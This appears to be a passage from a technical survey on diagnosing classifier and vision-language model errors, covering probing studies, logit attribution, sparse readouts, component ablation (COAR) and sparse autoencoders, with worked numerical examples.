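The main test used What'sUp, a set of photographs of household objects in controlled positions. In one photograph of a pair, a mug might be to the left of a plate, and in the other, to the right of it. A system has to choose the right caption for each photograph. As in MMVP, a pair counts as correct only if both choices are right, so chance is 25%. CLIP chooses the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the photograph. For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers asked whether the photograph showed what the caption described and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

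On the left/right pairs in subset A of What'sUp, CLIP got 2 of 103 pairs right (1.9%) and LLaVA-1.5 got 96 (93.2%). CLIP was right on about 49.0% of the single photographs, so it chose the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of the pairs, as we would expect from a readout that conflates left and right.

Learned expectations about how people usually arrange mugs and plates can't explain LLaVA-1.5's score, because each pair contains both arrangements. If the encoder had produced the same output for both photographs, LLaVA-1.5 would have ranked the same caption higher for both and failed the pair. The patch tokens must therefore distinguish left from right in nearly all of these pairs, in a form that a language model can use.

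CLIP's training data might still have been the problem, since its captions may rarely have required it to tell left from right. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data with the image encoder frozen. In a second version they added hard negatives, which are captions that are wrong in one detail, such as "on the right" in place of "on the left". They then changed other parts of both systems one at a time:

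| System | Left/right pairs correct |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on LLaVA-1.5's data | 1.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with hard negatives as well | 1.0% |
| CLIP with an average of patch tokens, fine-tuned | 9.7% |
| The same, with information about each patch's position | 22.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with patch tokens | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with only the summary token | 8.7% |

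The last two rows are the closest comparison because they show two versions of LLaVA-1.5 with the same language model and training data. The version with patch tokens scored 68.9%, while the version that received only the summary token scored below chance. The researchers retrained both with a method that adjusts few weights, which probably explains why the version with patch tokens did not reach 93.2%.

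These results suggest that the summary token has lost the distinction or holds it in a form that is hard to read. They don't prove that the distinction is gone, since a readout with only one vector to work from may have been harder to train. If it is gone, that explains why fine-tuning with a frozen image encoder failed, because a better text encoder can't match a caption to a difference that the image's embedding doesn't contain. Fine-tuning SigLIP, a similar model, with its image encoder unfrozen didn't help either, but the researchers had too little computing power to train from scratch or with very large batches. When they searched the main part of LLaVA-1.5's data for phrases that mention left or right, they found them in only about 2% of conversations.

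### The verdict depends on the layer

CLIP's summary token conflates the two photographs of the mug and the plate, but the patch tokens of the same encoder distinguish them. Whether we conclude that the encoder conflates the photographs therefore depends on which representation we examine.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* found its CLIP-blind pairs by comparing embeddings made from the summary token. LLaVA-1.5 never receives that token, so a high similarity between two summary tokens doesn't show that its language model lacked the information to tell the images apart. Li and colleagues converted the questions about these pairs into captions. CLIP matched 14.0% of the pairs correctly and LLaVA-1.5 matched 36.0%, while a model with a newer language model on the same frozen encoder matched 50.0%. The encoder's output therefore distinguished many of the pairs that CLIP got wrong. For the half that the best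 model got wrong, the comparison doesn't show whether the distinction was missing or present and unused.

The patch tokens reach the language model in a fixed order, so if one token represents a mug and another a plate, the model can infer from their places in the sequence which is on the left, even if the encoder never represented the relation "left of". This fits the modest improvement when the researchers added positions to CLIP's patch tokens, because averaging the tokens discards their order.

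A network can lose the distinction again when it later summarizes the image in a single vector. The researchers turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that, like CLIP, represents each picture by one vector, which they compared with the captions' vectors. The system got 95.1% of the left/right pairs right when the prompt included the question "Is the mug to the left of or to the right of the plate?", but none when the prompt only asked it to represent the image. One vector can evidently hold the distinction, but this system kept it only when the prompt asked about it.

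A readout can also fail on one question and succeed on another that needs the same information. LLaVA-1.5 got 52.9% of the front/behind pairs right when it judged captions with "yes" or "no", and 97.1% when it answered "front" or "behind". Phi-3-V, which combines the same frozen encoder with a different language model, got 13.7% right when it answered in words. These scores come from the best of several wordings tried for each model, so they show what the models can extract with a well-chosen prompt.

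### Bounds on two kinds of error

LLaVA-1.5's success shows that information was present where CLIP failed, but not how many of LLaVA's own errors also involve information that was present but unused. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to measure this for two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed the models 6,074 photographs of everyday scenes and asked for an object's colour, material or shape, as in "What is the color of the traffic light?", with a list of possible answers.

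They divide errors into two kinds. In a representation failure, the model's representations lack the evidence for the right answer, and in a utilization failure, the evidence is there but the model doesn't use it successfully. They probe the image tokens inside the language model for this evidence. These tokens come before the question, and each token can only draw on earlier ones, so the image tokens' representations depend on the image alone.

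If the traffic light is red, the probe works as follows:

1. At every layer, it applies the model's output layer to each image token inside the traffic light's outline, which ranks all the words in the vocabulary.
2. It computes the share of the other colour words that rank below "red", and averages this share over the tokens.
3. A logistic regression combines the averages from all the layers and decides whether there is evidence for red.

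A second probe uses the model's attention to check whether the model has located the traffic light. An error counts as a utilization failure only if both probes detect evidence. In a test of whether objects had a given property, the combined probe ranked a true case above a false one about 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen.

The probes found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. But a probe can report evidence that isn't there, so the researchers also derived a lower bound. Let u be the share of errors in which the evidence is present, and n the share in which the probe finds none. Let a be how often the probe misses evidence that is present, and c how often it correctly finds nothing when the evidence is absent. Then

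n = a·u + c·(1 − u) ≥ c·(1 − u)

and therefore

u ≥ 1 − n/c

Nobody can measure c directly, because nobody knows in which errors the evidence is absent. The researchers estimated c by adding noise to the object in each photograph, while keeping the object recognisable to people, and counting how often the probe then found nothing. They assume the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is really absent, which gives lower bounds on c of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

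For LLaVA, n is 15.6%, so the bound implies that the probe found nothing in at least about 69% of the noisy photographs. This figure depends on the assumption about noise. If the true value of c were 30%, the bound would be only 48%.

That assumption may fail when a model conflates two similar values. Noise weakens the evidence for every colour at once. But suppose the representation of a red light ranks "orange" first and "red" second. "Red" still outranks nine of the ten other colours, so it scores 0.9, and the probe may report that evidence for red is present. The study would then count the error as a failure to use the evidence, even though the model's representation favours the wrong colour. The paper doesn't report how often the probe would also have accepted the model's wrong answer, which would help show whether this happened.

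Some of the errors may also come from the labels. To get short lists of answers, the researchers merged the dataset's descriptions into broader ones, putting "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" under "triangular". Calling an octagonal stop sign "round" or "square" therefore counts as an error.

The researchers also tested their diagnosis by multiplying the weight of the model's attention to the object's region by about 7.4 relative to everything else. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others, but it also made about 5% of the previously right answers wrong. As predicted, the probes picked out errors that were easier to correct. But most of the errors with evidence remained, and the extra attention could also have corrected errors by strengthening a weak or ambiguous signal.

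This design is less vulnerable to a general bias towards "yes" than Zhang's study of yes/no questions, because the probe compares many possible answers. But this design covers only simple properties of one object that someone has already outlined. The researchers acknowledge that counting and relations between objects would need a different probe.

### When the probe reads what the output layer reads

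A distinction that a probe can read from an early layer might disappear before the model answers. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) avoids this problem by training a linear probe on the final representation, from which the output layer produces the first part of the answer. The output layer is also linear, apart from a normalisation step, so the probe can't do a more complex kind of computation than the output layer can.

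The task was to count repeated actions in videos. The researchers cut exercise videos into clips with 1 to 20 repetitions and generated simple animations in which one property changes a set number of times, such as a disc that flashes. They trained each probe on 1,000 labelled clips and tested it on others. The exercise clips used for testing came from videos not used in training. The table gives the average error in repetitions.

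| Model | Clips | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Exercise | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Exercise | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Animation | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Animation | 7.77 | 0.59 |

Since all counts were equally common, always answering "10" would give an average error of exactly 5. Three of the four answers in the table did worse than that, and the probe always did better.

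On the exercise videos, the probe's advantage was concentrated at high counts. For 14 to 20 repetitions, Qwen3-VL's average error was 13.43 and the probe's was 3.54. For 1 to 6 repetitions, each was within one of the correct count 58.9% of the time. The models' answers also clustered on a few numbers. When restricted to number words, Qwen3-VL answered "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 answered "eighteen", whatever the video showed.

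Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. The probe learned from its training clips that counts run from 1 to 20 and are equally common, but the models had no such examples. A model whose answers rose steadily with the true count but were all too low would have a large average error, even though a simple correction could fix its answers. Correlation is less sensitive to this problem because stretching or shifting the answers doesn't change it. After the researchers removed the effect of clip length, the correlation with the true count was 0.33 for Cosmos-Reason2's answers and 0.71 for the probe's, so the probe does recover more information.

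As a control, the researchers trained a probe on the same clips with shuffled labels. Its average error was 6.57, about what random guessing would give (6.65). This rules out some mistakes in the set-up, such as a leak between training and test clips. But unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, it can't show whether the probe itself learned the task. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new clips, so even a very powerful probe would have failed.

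It is also unclear what information the probe uses. All the animations last four seconds, so more repetitions mean faster ones, and a representation of speed would be enough to predict the count. The models also received only about 16 frames of each animation. Seeing every cycle separately takes at least two frames per cycle, so 16 frames are too few to count 20 flashes one by one. Yet the probe was within one of the right count over 90% of the time, even at high counts. It probably relied on some pattern that changes with the count, and the model would still have to turn that pattern into a number. The probe's accuracy still shows that this information reaches the output layer, but it doesn't show that the model has counted correctly and fails only to report the result.

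### Differences without names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that vision-language models can fail to use a difference they represent because they compare things by naming them. A model that can call one shape a star and another a circle can compare the words, but it may fail when it has no word for either shape, even though their representations differ.

They tested this with matching tasks. A model sees a marked item in one picture and has to find its match among four items in a second picture, so chance is 25%. The researchers measured the similarity between the marked item's representation and each candidate's, and chose the most similar candidate. Unlike a trained probe, this method has no trainable parameters, so it can't learn the task itself. They reported results from the layer where it worked best, which makes its scores somewhat optimistic.

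| Model and items | Best answer by the model | Most similar representation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, common shapes | 97.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, invented squiggles | 29.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, parts of objects with a name | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, parts without a name | 47.9% | 61.6% |

A bicycle's pedal is a named part, and the joint between two tubes of its frame is an unnamed one. Unnamed items were harder for the similarity measure too, so they differ from named items in more than lacking a name. But the gap between representation and answer was also larger for unnamed items in every comparison except InternVL3.5-2B on parts of objects, where it was 22.8 points for named parts and 17.4 for unnamed ones. That model was close to chance on both when it answered directly.

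Reasoning in words can make a model less accurate when there is no good word for what it sees. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 57.1% of the squiggles when it answered immediately and 37.7% when it reasoned step by step, apparently because its own descriptions misled it.

One experiment tested whether names matter by teaching two models to name the squiggles one at a time, without training them to compare squiggles across pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B's matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings as names, 70.2% with human names such as "John", and 86.0% with words for ordinary objects. Gemma3-4B's accuracy rose from 30.5% to between 41.0% and 65.1%, depending on the kind of name, and random strings helped it most. This is good evidence that a name is enough to let a model use the difference, but weaker evidence that names alone are responsible, because the training also gave the models practice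 at looking closely at squiggles, and the experiment did not include equally long training without names for comparison.

The models didn't need names to match shapes. The researchers trained the same two models directly on 1,000 pairs of pictures of squiggles, then tested them on small mazes, which had not appeared in training. Qwen3-VL-2B matched 90.5% of mazes on a 5 × 5 grid, up from 28.6% before the training, and Gemma3-4B matched 99.3%. This training couldn't have taught the models names for mazes, so they had apparently learned to compare shapes more directly.

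After learning names, Qwen3-VL-2B reached 86.0%, well above its 74.2% on the similarity measure before training, so the earlier score was not an upper limit on what the model could achieve. The training may have improved the representations, or the simple measure may have missed information that was already there.

### Sorting errors by where a probe succeeds

Researchers can train probes in several places and use the pattern of successes to locate an error. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, did this for questions about scatter plots. They distinguish perceptual failures, in which the vision encoder doesn't represent the information, from extraction failures, in which it does but the language model can't get it out. In a simpler classifier, these would be errors of the encoder and errors of the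 head, the readout attached to it. With probes in both the encoder and the language model, the sorting looks like this:

| Probe on the encoder | Probe on the language model | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The encoder |
| Succeeds | Fails | The connection between the two |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The steps from the language model's representation to the answer |

The plots contained up to 16 points, each with its own combination of shape and colour, such as a red square. The researchers trained linear probes to predict each point's coordinates and tested them on combinations of coordinates that had not appeared in training. In all three models they examined, the probes on the vision encoder were right 100% of the time, so when a model gives wrong coordinates on such plots, the error must come from a later step.

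The models differed in those later steps. When asked to list every point's coordinates, LLaMA-3.2 was right 91% of the time on the simplest plots and 20% on the fullest ones. LLaVA-OneVision fell from 60% to 20%, and probes inside its language model also did much worse than those on its encoder. InternVL3 listed coordinates almost perfectly, and probes inside its language model stayed fairly accurate. These results are consistent with LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision losing the information on the way from the encoder to the language model.

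The probes were linear, however, so LLaVA-OneVision's language model may still contain the coordinates in a form that a linear probe can't read, as in the example of the four animals. The second row of the table is therefore less certain than the third.

The researchers also gave the models the correct coordinates as text. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision then did much better on questions such as the distance between two points, so their arithmetic was mostly adequate. But the coordinates made all three models worse on questions about overall patterns in up to 128 points, such as whether two quantities were correlated. A diagnosis for one kind of question may not hold for another, even with the same model and the same kind of picture.

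### Missing information and lucky guesses

Most of these studies place the main problem after the encoder, but some errors seem to come from missing information. If the bounds in *Encoded but Unused* are right, representation failures could account for up to 22.5% of LLaVA's errors and 39.0% of Qwen's. In the matching tasks of Shahgir and colleagues, two Gemma3 models matched unfamiliar faces correctly about a third of the time, and the similarity measure did so only 42% to 43% of the time. The representations of these faces may really be too similar. A trained probe might distinguish more of them, however, so this is weaker evidence of missing information than the exact collisions that Ozbulak and colleagues constructed.

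Conversely, a model can answer correctly even though its encoder supplied too little information. Shahgir and colleagues cite 2025 work by Takishita and others in which the language model compensated for weak visual representations. For example, a model shown a black-and-white photograph of a banana can say that bananas are yellow without any evidence from the picture. We then can't learn anything about the encoder from a correct answer. Pairs such as those in What'sUp guard against this, because no single guess is right for both pictures.

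A language model isn't always the better readout either. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that CLIP learned many rare concepts from its huge set of captioned web images, but that the language models attached to its encoder were trained on too few examples to connect those concepts with words. CLIP's simple comparison may therefore name a rare bird species correctly when the language model fails. Both use the same encoder, so a researcher who tested only the language model might wrongly conclude that the encoder can't tell that species from its relatives.

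## Which part of the network produced the error?

A network may classify a husky as a wolf even though a probe on its last hidden layer can distinguish the two animals. The readout then either doesn't use the distinction or gives other features more weight. If the readout is linear, we can calculate how much each feature contributed to the wrong answer. The earlier layers don't reduce to a simple sum, so researchers remove parts of them and measure how the answer changes.

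### Splitting the difference between two logits

Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, plus a constant. Subtracting the true class's logit from the predicted class's gives

z_pred − z_true = Σ_j (w_pred,j − w_true,j) h_j + (b_pred − b_true)

The wrong class beats the true one if this difference is positive. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution.

In an invented example, a network with three features misclassifies a husky in snow as a wolf. The constants for the two classes are equal, so they cancel in the difference between the two scores.

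| Feature | Activation | Weight for "wolf" | Weight for "husky" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue eyes | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Curled tail | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| Snow | 2 | 1 | 0 | +2 |

The contributions add up to 0.45, so the network predicts "wolf". The dog's eyes and tail favour "husky", but the snow outweighs them. If we set the snow feature to zero, the total falls to −1.55 and the network predicts "husky".

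Changing one feature corrects this error because its contribution of 2 is larger than the 0.45 lead of the wrong class, "wolf". Suppose instead that three features contributed 0.3 each and the rest contributed −0.45 in total. The lead would still be 0.45, but removing any one of the three would leave "wolf" ahead by 0.15.

The result also depends on what we replace the feature with. If most photographs in the dataset contain some snow and the feature averages 1.6, zero is an unusual value for it. Replacing 2 with the average would leave "wolf" ahead by 0.05.

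We can't tell from the contributions whether the encoder has merged the husky with a real wolf. If a wolf in snow also had the representation (2, 0.5, 2), it would have the same contributions, and setting the snow feature to zero would make the network call the wolf a husky. So to diagnose a conflation, we also have to make the same change to the inputs that the network confuses with the misclassified one.

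### A readout that uses few features

ResNet-50's readout computes each logit from 2,048 numbers, so an error can be the sum of hundreds of small contributions. Wong and colleagues made such sums easier to inspect by training a new readout with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. They used a method called the elastic net. For a readout with a single output, it chooses the weights β and constant β₀ that minimise

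(1/2N) Σ_i (β · h_i + β₀ − y_i)² + λ [ (1 − α)/2 · Σ_j β_j² + α Σ_j |β_j| ]

Here h_i is the representation of training example i, y_i is the target output and N is the number of examples. The first part measures how badly the readout fits the examples, and the second part penalises large weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the squares and absolute values of the weights. A classifier needs a different measure of fit, but the penalty stays the same.

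The absolute values in the penalty make some weights exactly zero. For example, if a weight's best value without a penalty is 0.3, minimising ½(β − 0.3)² + 0.5|β| gives β = 0, because moving β away from zero increases the penalty by more than it reduces the first term. With a squared penalty, minimising ½(β − 0.3)² + 0.25β² gives β = 0.2, so the weight shrinks but doesn't reach zero. The squared part of the elastic net is still useful because it makes features that carry nearly the same information enter the readout together.

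The researchers fitted a series of readouts with weaker and weaker penalties. They kept the one with the fewest features whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. This is the readout with 20 to 30 features per class, which was only slightly less accurate than the original, dense one. They then tested how much of each readout's accuracy came from the ten largest weights for each class:

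| Readout | All features | Ten largest weights only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

In the dense readout, the ten most important features and the other 2,038 are about equally accurate on their own, so someone who inspects only the top ten misses much of what determines the answer. The sparse readout's ten largest weights account for nearly all of its accuracy.

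People also found the sparse readout easier to predict. Given five features and their weights for an unnamed class, they picked which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They chose correctly 63.0% of the time for the sparse readout and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

### Errors that depend on one feature

Wong and colleagues ranked the features behind each error by their contributions to the logit difference. Setting one feature to zero corrected over 30% of errors, but this result is for the classifier with the new sparse readout, not the original network. Both have the same encoder, so a photograph activates the same features in each, but the original's dense readout weights them differently. An error that depends on one feature in the sparse classifier may depend on many in the original, or may not occur there.

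A diagnosis made on the sparse classifier can still suggest a test for the original. The researchers examined Debiased-BERT, a language model whose developers had trained it not to treat words for religions and other identities as signs of a toxic comment. In the sparse classifier, those words counted as evidence that a comment was harmless. When the researchers added "christianity" to comments that the sparse classifier had correctly called toxic, it called 74.4% of them non-toxic. The model with its original readout called 62.2% of the same comments non-toxic, although the problem would have been hard to notice from that readout's weights.

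To test whether people could see the pattern behind an error, the researchers showed them pictures of what a feature responds to and asked whether that pattern was in the photograph. People said it was 70.7% of the time for the responsible feature and 16.6% of the time for a random feature, which served as a control.

This experiment used another network, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its sparse version was 57.65% accurate and used about 39 features per class, and 26% of its errors could each be traced to a single feature. The 70.7% applies only to those errors. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that in about 18% of this network's errors, one feature decided the answer and people could see its pattern in the photograph.

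In those cases, the encoder probably detected something that is really there, and either the readout gave it too much weight or the label is wrong. In the other 29.3%, the encoder may have detected a pattern that is absent, or people may have failed to recognise the pattern from an artificial picture of it.

### Changing the photograph

Setting a feature to zero tests only the readout. To test the whole network, Wong and colleagues changed the photographs. They first had to find out what a feature responds to, so they showed people the three photographs that activated it most in each of two classes and asked what all six had in common. Photographs from a single class would have been less informative, because they also share many things that don't affect the feature.

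This is how the researchers found that the network associates fences with "ballplayer" and water with "snorkel". They then took photographs of other things, marked a region by hand and blended in a fence or water from images on the web. The sparse classifier consistently changed its answer to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", and in some cases the original classifier did too. The researchers give examples rather than a success rate, so we don't know how often this would work on a random photograph.

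They tried something similar with film reviews. They picked a feature that a positive word activated and replaced the word with one that had the opposite effect on the feature, such as "irritating" for "likable". The sparse classifier's answer changed in 73.1% of reviews, compared with 52.2% when they chose words using the dense readout. This test confirms that the chosen features affect the classifier's answer, but it doesn't reveal a mistake, because a review with "irritating" in place of "likable" really is more negative.

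The sparse readout also gives a clue about which classes the network confuses, since classes that shared more features tended to have more errors between them. For example, the adversarially trained network's readout used several of the same features for piers and suspension bridges, and the network confused the two in 16% of cases in one direction and 24% in the other. The logit formula suggests that sharing features contributes to these errors, because a feature with the same weight for both classes adds nothing to the difference between their logits, and the network has to distinguish them with its other features. But piers and suspension bridges also look alike, which could explain both the shared features and the errors.

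### Removing random sets of components

None of these calculations identifies the earlier part of the network that produced a misleading feature. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) presents a method for this called COAR (component attribution via regression), which estimates how much each component of a network affects its answer to one input. In ResNet-50, the components were 22,720 convolutional filters, each a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in an image to detect a pattern.

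COAR measures the answer by its margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The margin is negative when the network is wrong. For one photograph, the method works as follows:

1. It picks a random 5% of the filters, or 1,136, and sets their weights to zero.
2. It runs the altered network on the photograph and records the margin.
3. It repeats this with 100,000 random sets.
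4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the margin from which filters remain: margin ≈ b + Σ_i w_i m_i, where m_i is 1 if filter i remains and 0 if it is gone.

The weight w_i estimates how much filter i adds to the margin. If w_i is negative, the filter pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and removing the filter should help.

A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one filter at a time, but it can miss filters that do the same job. Suppose filters A and B both detect snow, and either is enough to make the network call a husky a wolf. The margin is −1 with either or both filters and +2 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each filter an effect of zero. If all four combinations are equally common, regression gives each an effect of 1.5, because removing A raises the average margin from −1 to +0.5.

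When each run removes a random 5%, though, both filters are missing in only about one run in 400, and the estimated effect of removing each falls to about 0.15. The linear formula then predicts a margin of about −0.7 without either filter, but the true margin is +2. COAR can therefore detect that such filters matter but underestimate the effect of removing both.

To test the formula, Shah and colleagues removed new random sets of filters and compared the predicted margins with the actual margins. For ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.65 with COAR, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and 0.34 with leave-one-out, the next-best method. With only 20,000 random sets, COAR still did better than leave-one-out, which takes more runs because it removes each of the 22,720 filters in turn.

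Some of the rest may come from combined effects like those of A and B. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that many methods of this kind assume that effects add up, and that finding joint effects requires more terms in the formula. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components in a transformer, which take over when others are removed. It compares how much each remaining component matters before and after the main ones are removed. In a test on one model and one benchmark, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other component 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network.

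### Correcting errors by removing filters

Shah and colleagues used COAR's estimates to choose which filters to remove to correct an error. Removing a filter that lowers the margin for every photograph would change the network everywhere, so they looked for filters that are harmful mainly for the target photographs T and not for a set R of reference photographs. They scored each filter by

τ_i = (μ_i(T) − μ_i(R)) / √(σ_i²(T)/|T| + σ_i²(R)/|R|)

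where μ_i and σ_i² are the average and variance of w_i over a set, and |T| and |R| are the sizes of the two sets. They then removed the filters with the most negative scores.

In one example, ResNet-50 classified a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, and removing three filters corrected the error. The researchers could correct every error in ImageNet's validation set this way, but each one needed its own edit, and they did not combine the edits into one better network. The median loss of accuracy from an edit was at most 0.2%, or about 100 of the set's 50,000 photographs. In the pen example, the photographs whose margins changed most, in either direction, also contained pen-like objects.

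Removing a few filters also made the network misclassify photographs that it had previously got right. The network has so many filters that removing some small set of them may change the answer even if that set didn't cause the original error.

The researchers report that the filters they removed came mainly from the last few layers. For example, they say more than 25% came from the final convolutions of the last three blocks. But those three layers contain 6,144 of the 22,720 filters, or 27%, so choosing filters at random would give about the same share.

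Edits that target whole groups of errors are more informative, because the researchers could choose filters using a few images and test the edit on others.

| Problem | Components removed | Accuracy before and after | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds photographed on land | 210 of 22,720 | 64% → 83% | No loss in average accuracy |
| Blond men in celebrity photographs | 26 of 22,720 | 47% → 85% | Overall accuracy fell by 5% |
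| A blue square that triggers "airplane" | 25 of 2,306 | 37% → 84% | At most 1 point lost without the square |
| Misleading words in the picture (CLIP) | 300 of 82,944 | 54% → 86% | No loss on pictures without such words |

In the first two rows, the accuracy is for the group on which the network did worst.

The blue square is the clearest case because the researchers deliberately added it to half the airplane photographs in a small network's training data. The network learned to classify images containing the square as airplanes. The researchers then used COAR to compare ten photographs with and without the square, so only the square could explain a difference between the two sets. Heatmaps of what activates the removed filters suggest that those filters respond to the square.

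The researchers chose the CLIP components using pictures to which they had digitally added words. The 54% and 86% figures are for photographs of objects with real written labels, such as a household object with "taxi" on it. So the edit seems to affect how CLIP responds to writing in general, not only in the pictures used to choose the components.

### From components to learned features

A filter that matters for an error may be hard to interpret. Shah and colleagues looked at the photographs for which a given filter helped most. For some filters, the photographs all contained purple flowers or watch faces, but for others they had nothing obvious in common. We would expect this if the network stores features as overlapping directions rather than storing one feature per filter.

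Sparse autoencoders try to recover such directions. The version that Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z is much longer than h, and its entries are called latents. Each latent z_k has a direction d_k, which is a column of W_dec. Training makes ĥ close to h while penalising the average absolute value of the latents. The same kind of penalty makes weights zero in the elastic net, and here it makes most latents zero for any one input.

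If the autoencoder reads the layer just before a linear readout, we can split a logit difference among the latents. Let e = h − ĥ be what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Apart from constants,

z_pred − z_true = Σ_k z_k (w_pred − w_true) · d_k + (w_pred − w_true) · e

The z on the left stands for the logits. For an earlier layer, we have to change a latent, run the rest of the network and compare the new answer with the original.

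### Latents linked to a text classifier's errors

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for finding latents associated with errors. The example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Its activations have 768 numbers per token. The autoencoder has 6,144 latents, at most eight of which can be active for each token.

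For each latent, the tool makes a confusion matrix from the articles that activate it at least once. A user who wants to know why the model calls technology articles "business" can rank the latents by the share of their articles misclassified this way. The user then sees the passages that activate a latent most, its confusion matrix, and how the model's confidence in each class changes with the strength of the latent's activation. The user can also type in new text to see whether it activates the latent.

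These groups come from the diagnosed model's own activations, whereas Domino uses CLIP to find its slices. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the groups still show only correlations. An article about a technology company's profits may activate a latent for finance and another for software. Both will appear linked to the error, even if the classifier uses only one. The tool doesn't remove latents to find out which matters.

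Five doctoral students who study interpretability tried the tool for 30 minutes each. They found the rankings helpful, but some latents had no clear meaning, and others had high error rates on passages that seemed ambiguous. Because the tool displayed only a few words around each activation, the students couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong.

Finding the right latents to test is difficult, particularly when they are rarely active. To a first approximation, a latent's average effect on a score is the average of z_k × Γ, where z_k is the latent's strength and Γ is how sensitive the score is to it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains why multiplying the average strength by the average sensitivity can give the wrong answer. Suppose a latent has a strength of 10 in one photograph out of 100 and zero in the rest. Let Γ be +1 in that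 photograph and −0.1 in the others. The average of z_k × Γ is 10/100 = +0.1, but multiplying the average strength (0.1) by the average sensitivity (−0.089) gives −0.0089, which has the wrong sign. To explain an error, it is therefore safer to calculate a latent's effect on the misclassified inputs than to rely on dataset averages.

### Changing latents in a vision-language model

*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets users change latents and see the effect on the model's answer. Its autoencoder turns each 1,024-number vector inside a CLIP image encoder into 32,768 latents. For each word of the answer, the tool gives more weight to latents from the parts of the picture that the language model attends to. It then groups latents that are active for the same words, so users can remove a whole group at once.

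The researchers describe three cases with LLaVA-Next-8B, a model from 2024:

| Picture | Model's answer | What the latents suggested | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cup on a gloved hand | "On a surface" | The encoder had detected a glove | They mentioned a mitten in the question, and the model answered correctly |
| An elderly person standing with a walker | "Sitting" | Latents for a wheelchair and for sitting were active | They removed these latents, and the answer became "standing" |
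| A drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit | "Duck" | Latents for both animals were active | They removed duck latents and strengthened rabbit latents, and the answer became "rabbit" |

In the cup example, the model seems to represent the distinction but not use it. But the researchers tested this by rewording the question, not by changing a latent, and the model may choose a more detailed option whatever the picture shows. Asking the reworded question about a cup on a table would help rule this out. The drawing isn't an example of an error, since both answers are right. Also, strengthening the rabbit latents might make the model mention rabbits even if those latents had no part in its first answer.

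The walker example is the best evidence that a misleading feature produced an error, but the question had only two possible answers, so any large enough change to the representation could have flipped the answer. A stronger test would also remove equally active but unrelated latents. Lim and colleagues warn that a concept can reappear through a related latent after one is removed, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the concept was irrelevant.

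Sharma tested whether latents with a recognisable meaning affect the answers of a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The study did not specifically select errors. Sharma chose eight such latents, including ones for landing gear and cabin windows, and took the 50 image patches that activated each most. Blurring the area around these patches changed the network's answer in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same picture. Setting the latent itself to zero everywhere in the picture never changed the answer.

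Blurring an area reduced the margin by 4.9 on average, whereas removing one latent reduced it by only 0.11. Blurring removes everything the network could detect in that area, and many latents may respond to the same landing gear. Removing a random latent had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because most latents are inactive in any given picture. The latents helped locate parts of the picture that mattered, but none was decisive by itself.

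### Features that the autoencoder splits or merges

An autoencoder may split one of the network's features among several latents. Suppose it represents snow in the husky example with five latents that each contribute 0.4 to the logit difference, for the same total of 2 as before. Removing any one of them still leaves "wolf" ahead by 0.05, so testing latents one at a time would wrongly suggest that snow didn't decide the answer. VisualScratchpad lets the user remove them as a group, which avoids this mistake if the user finds all five.

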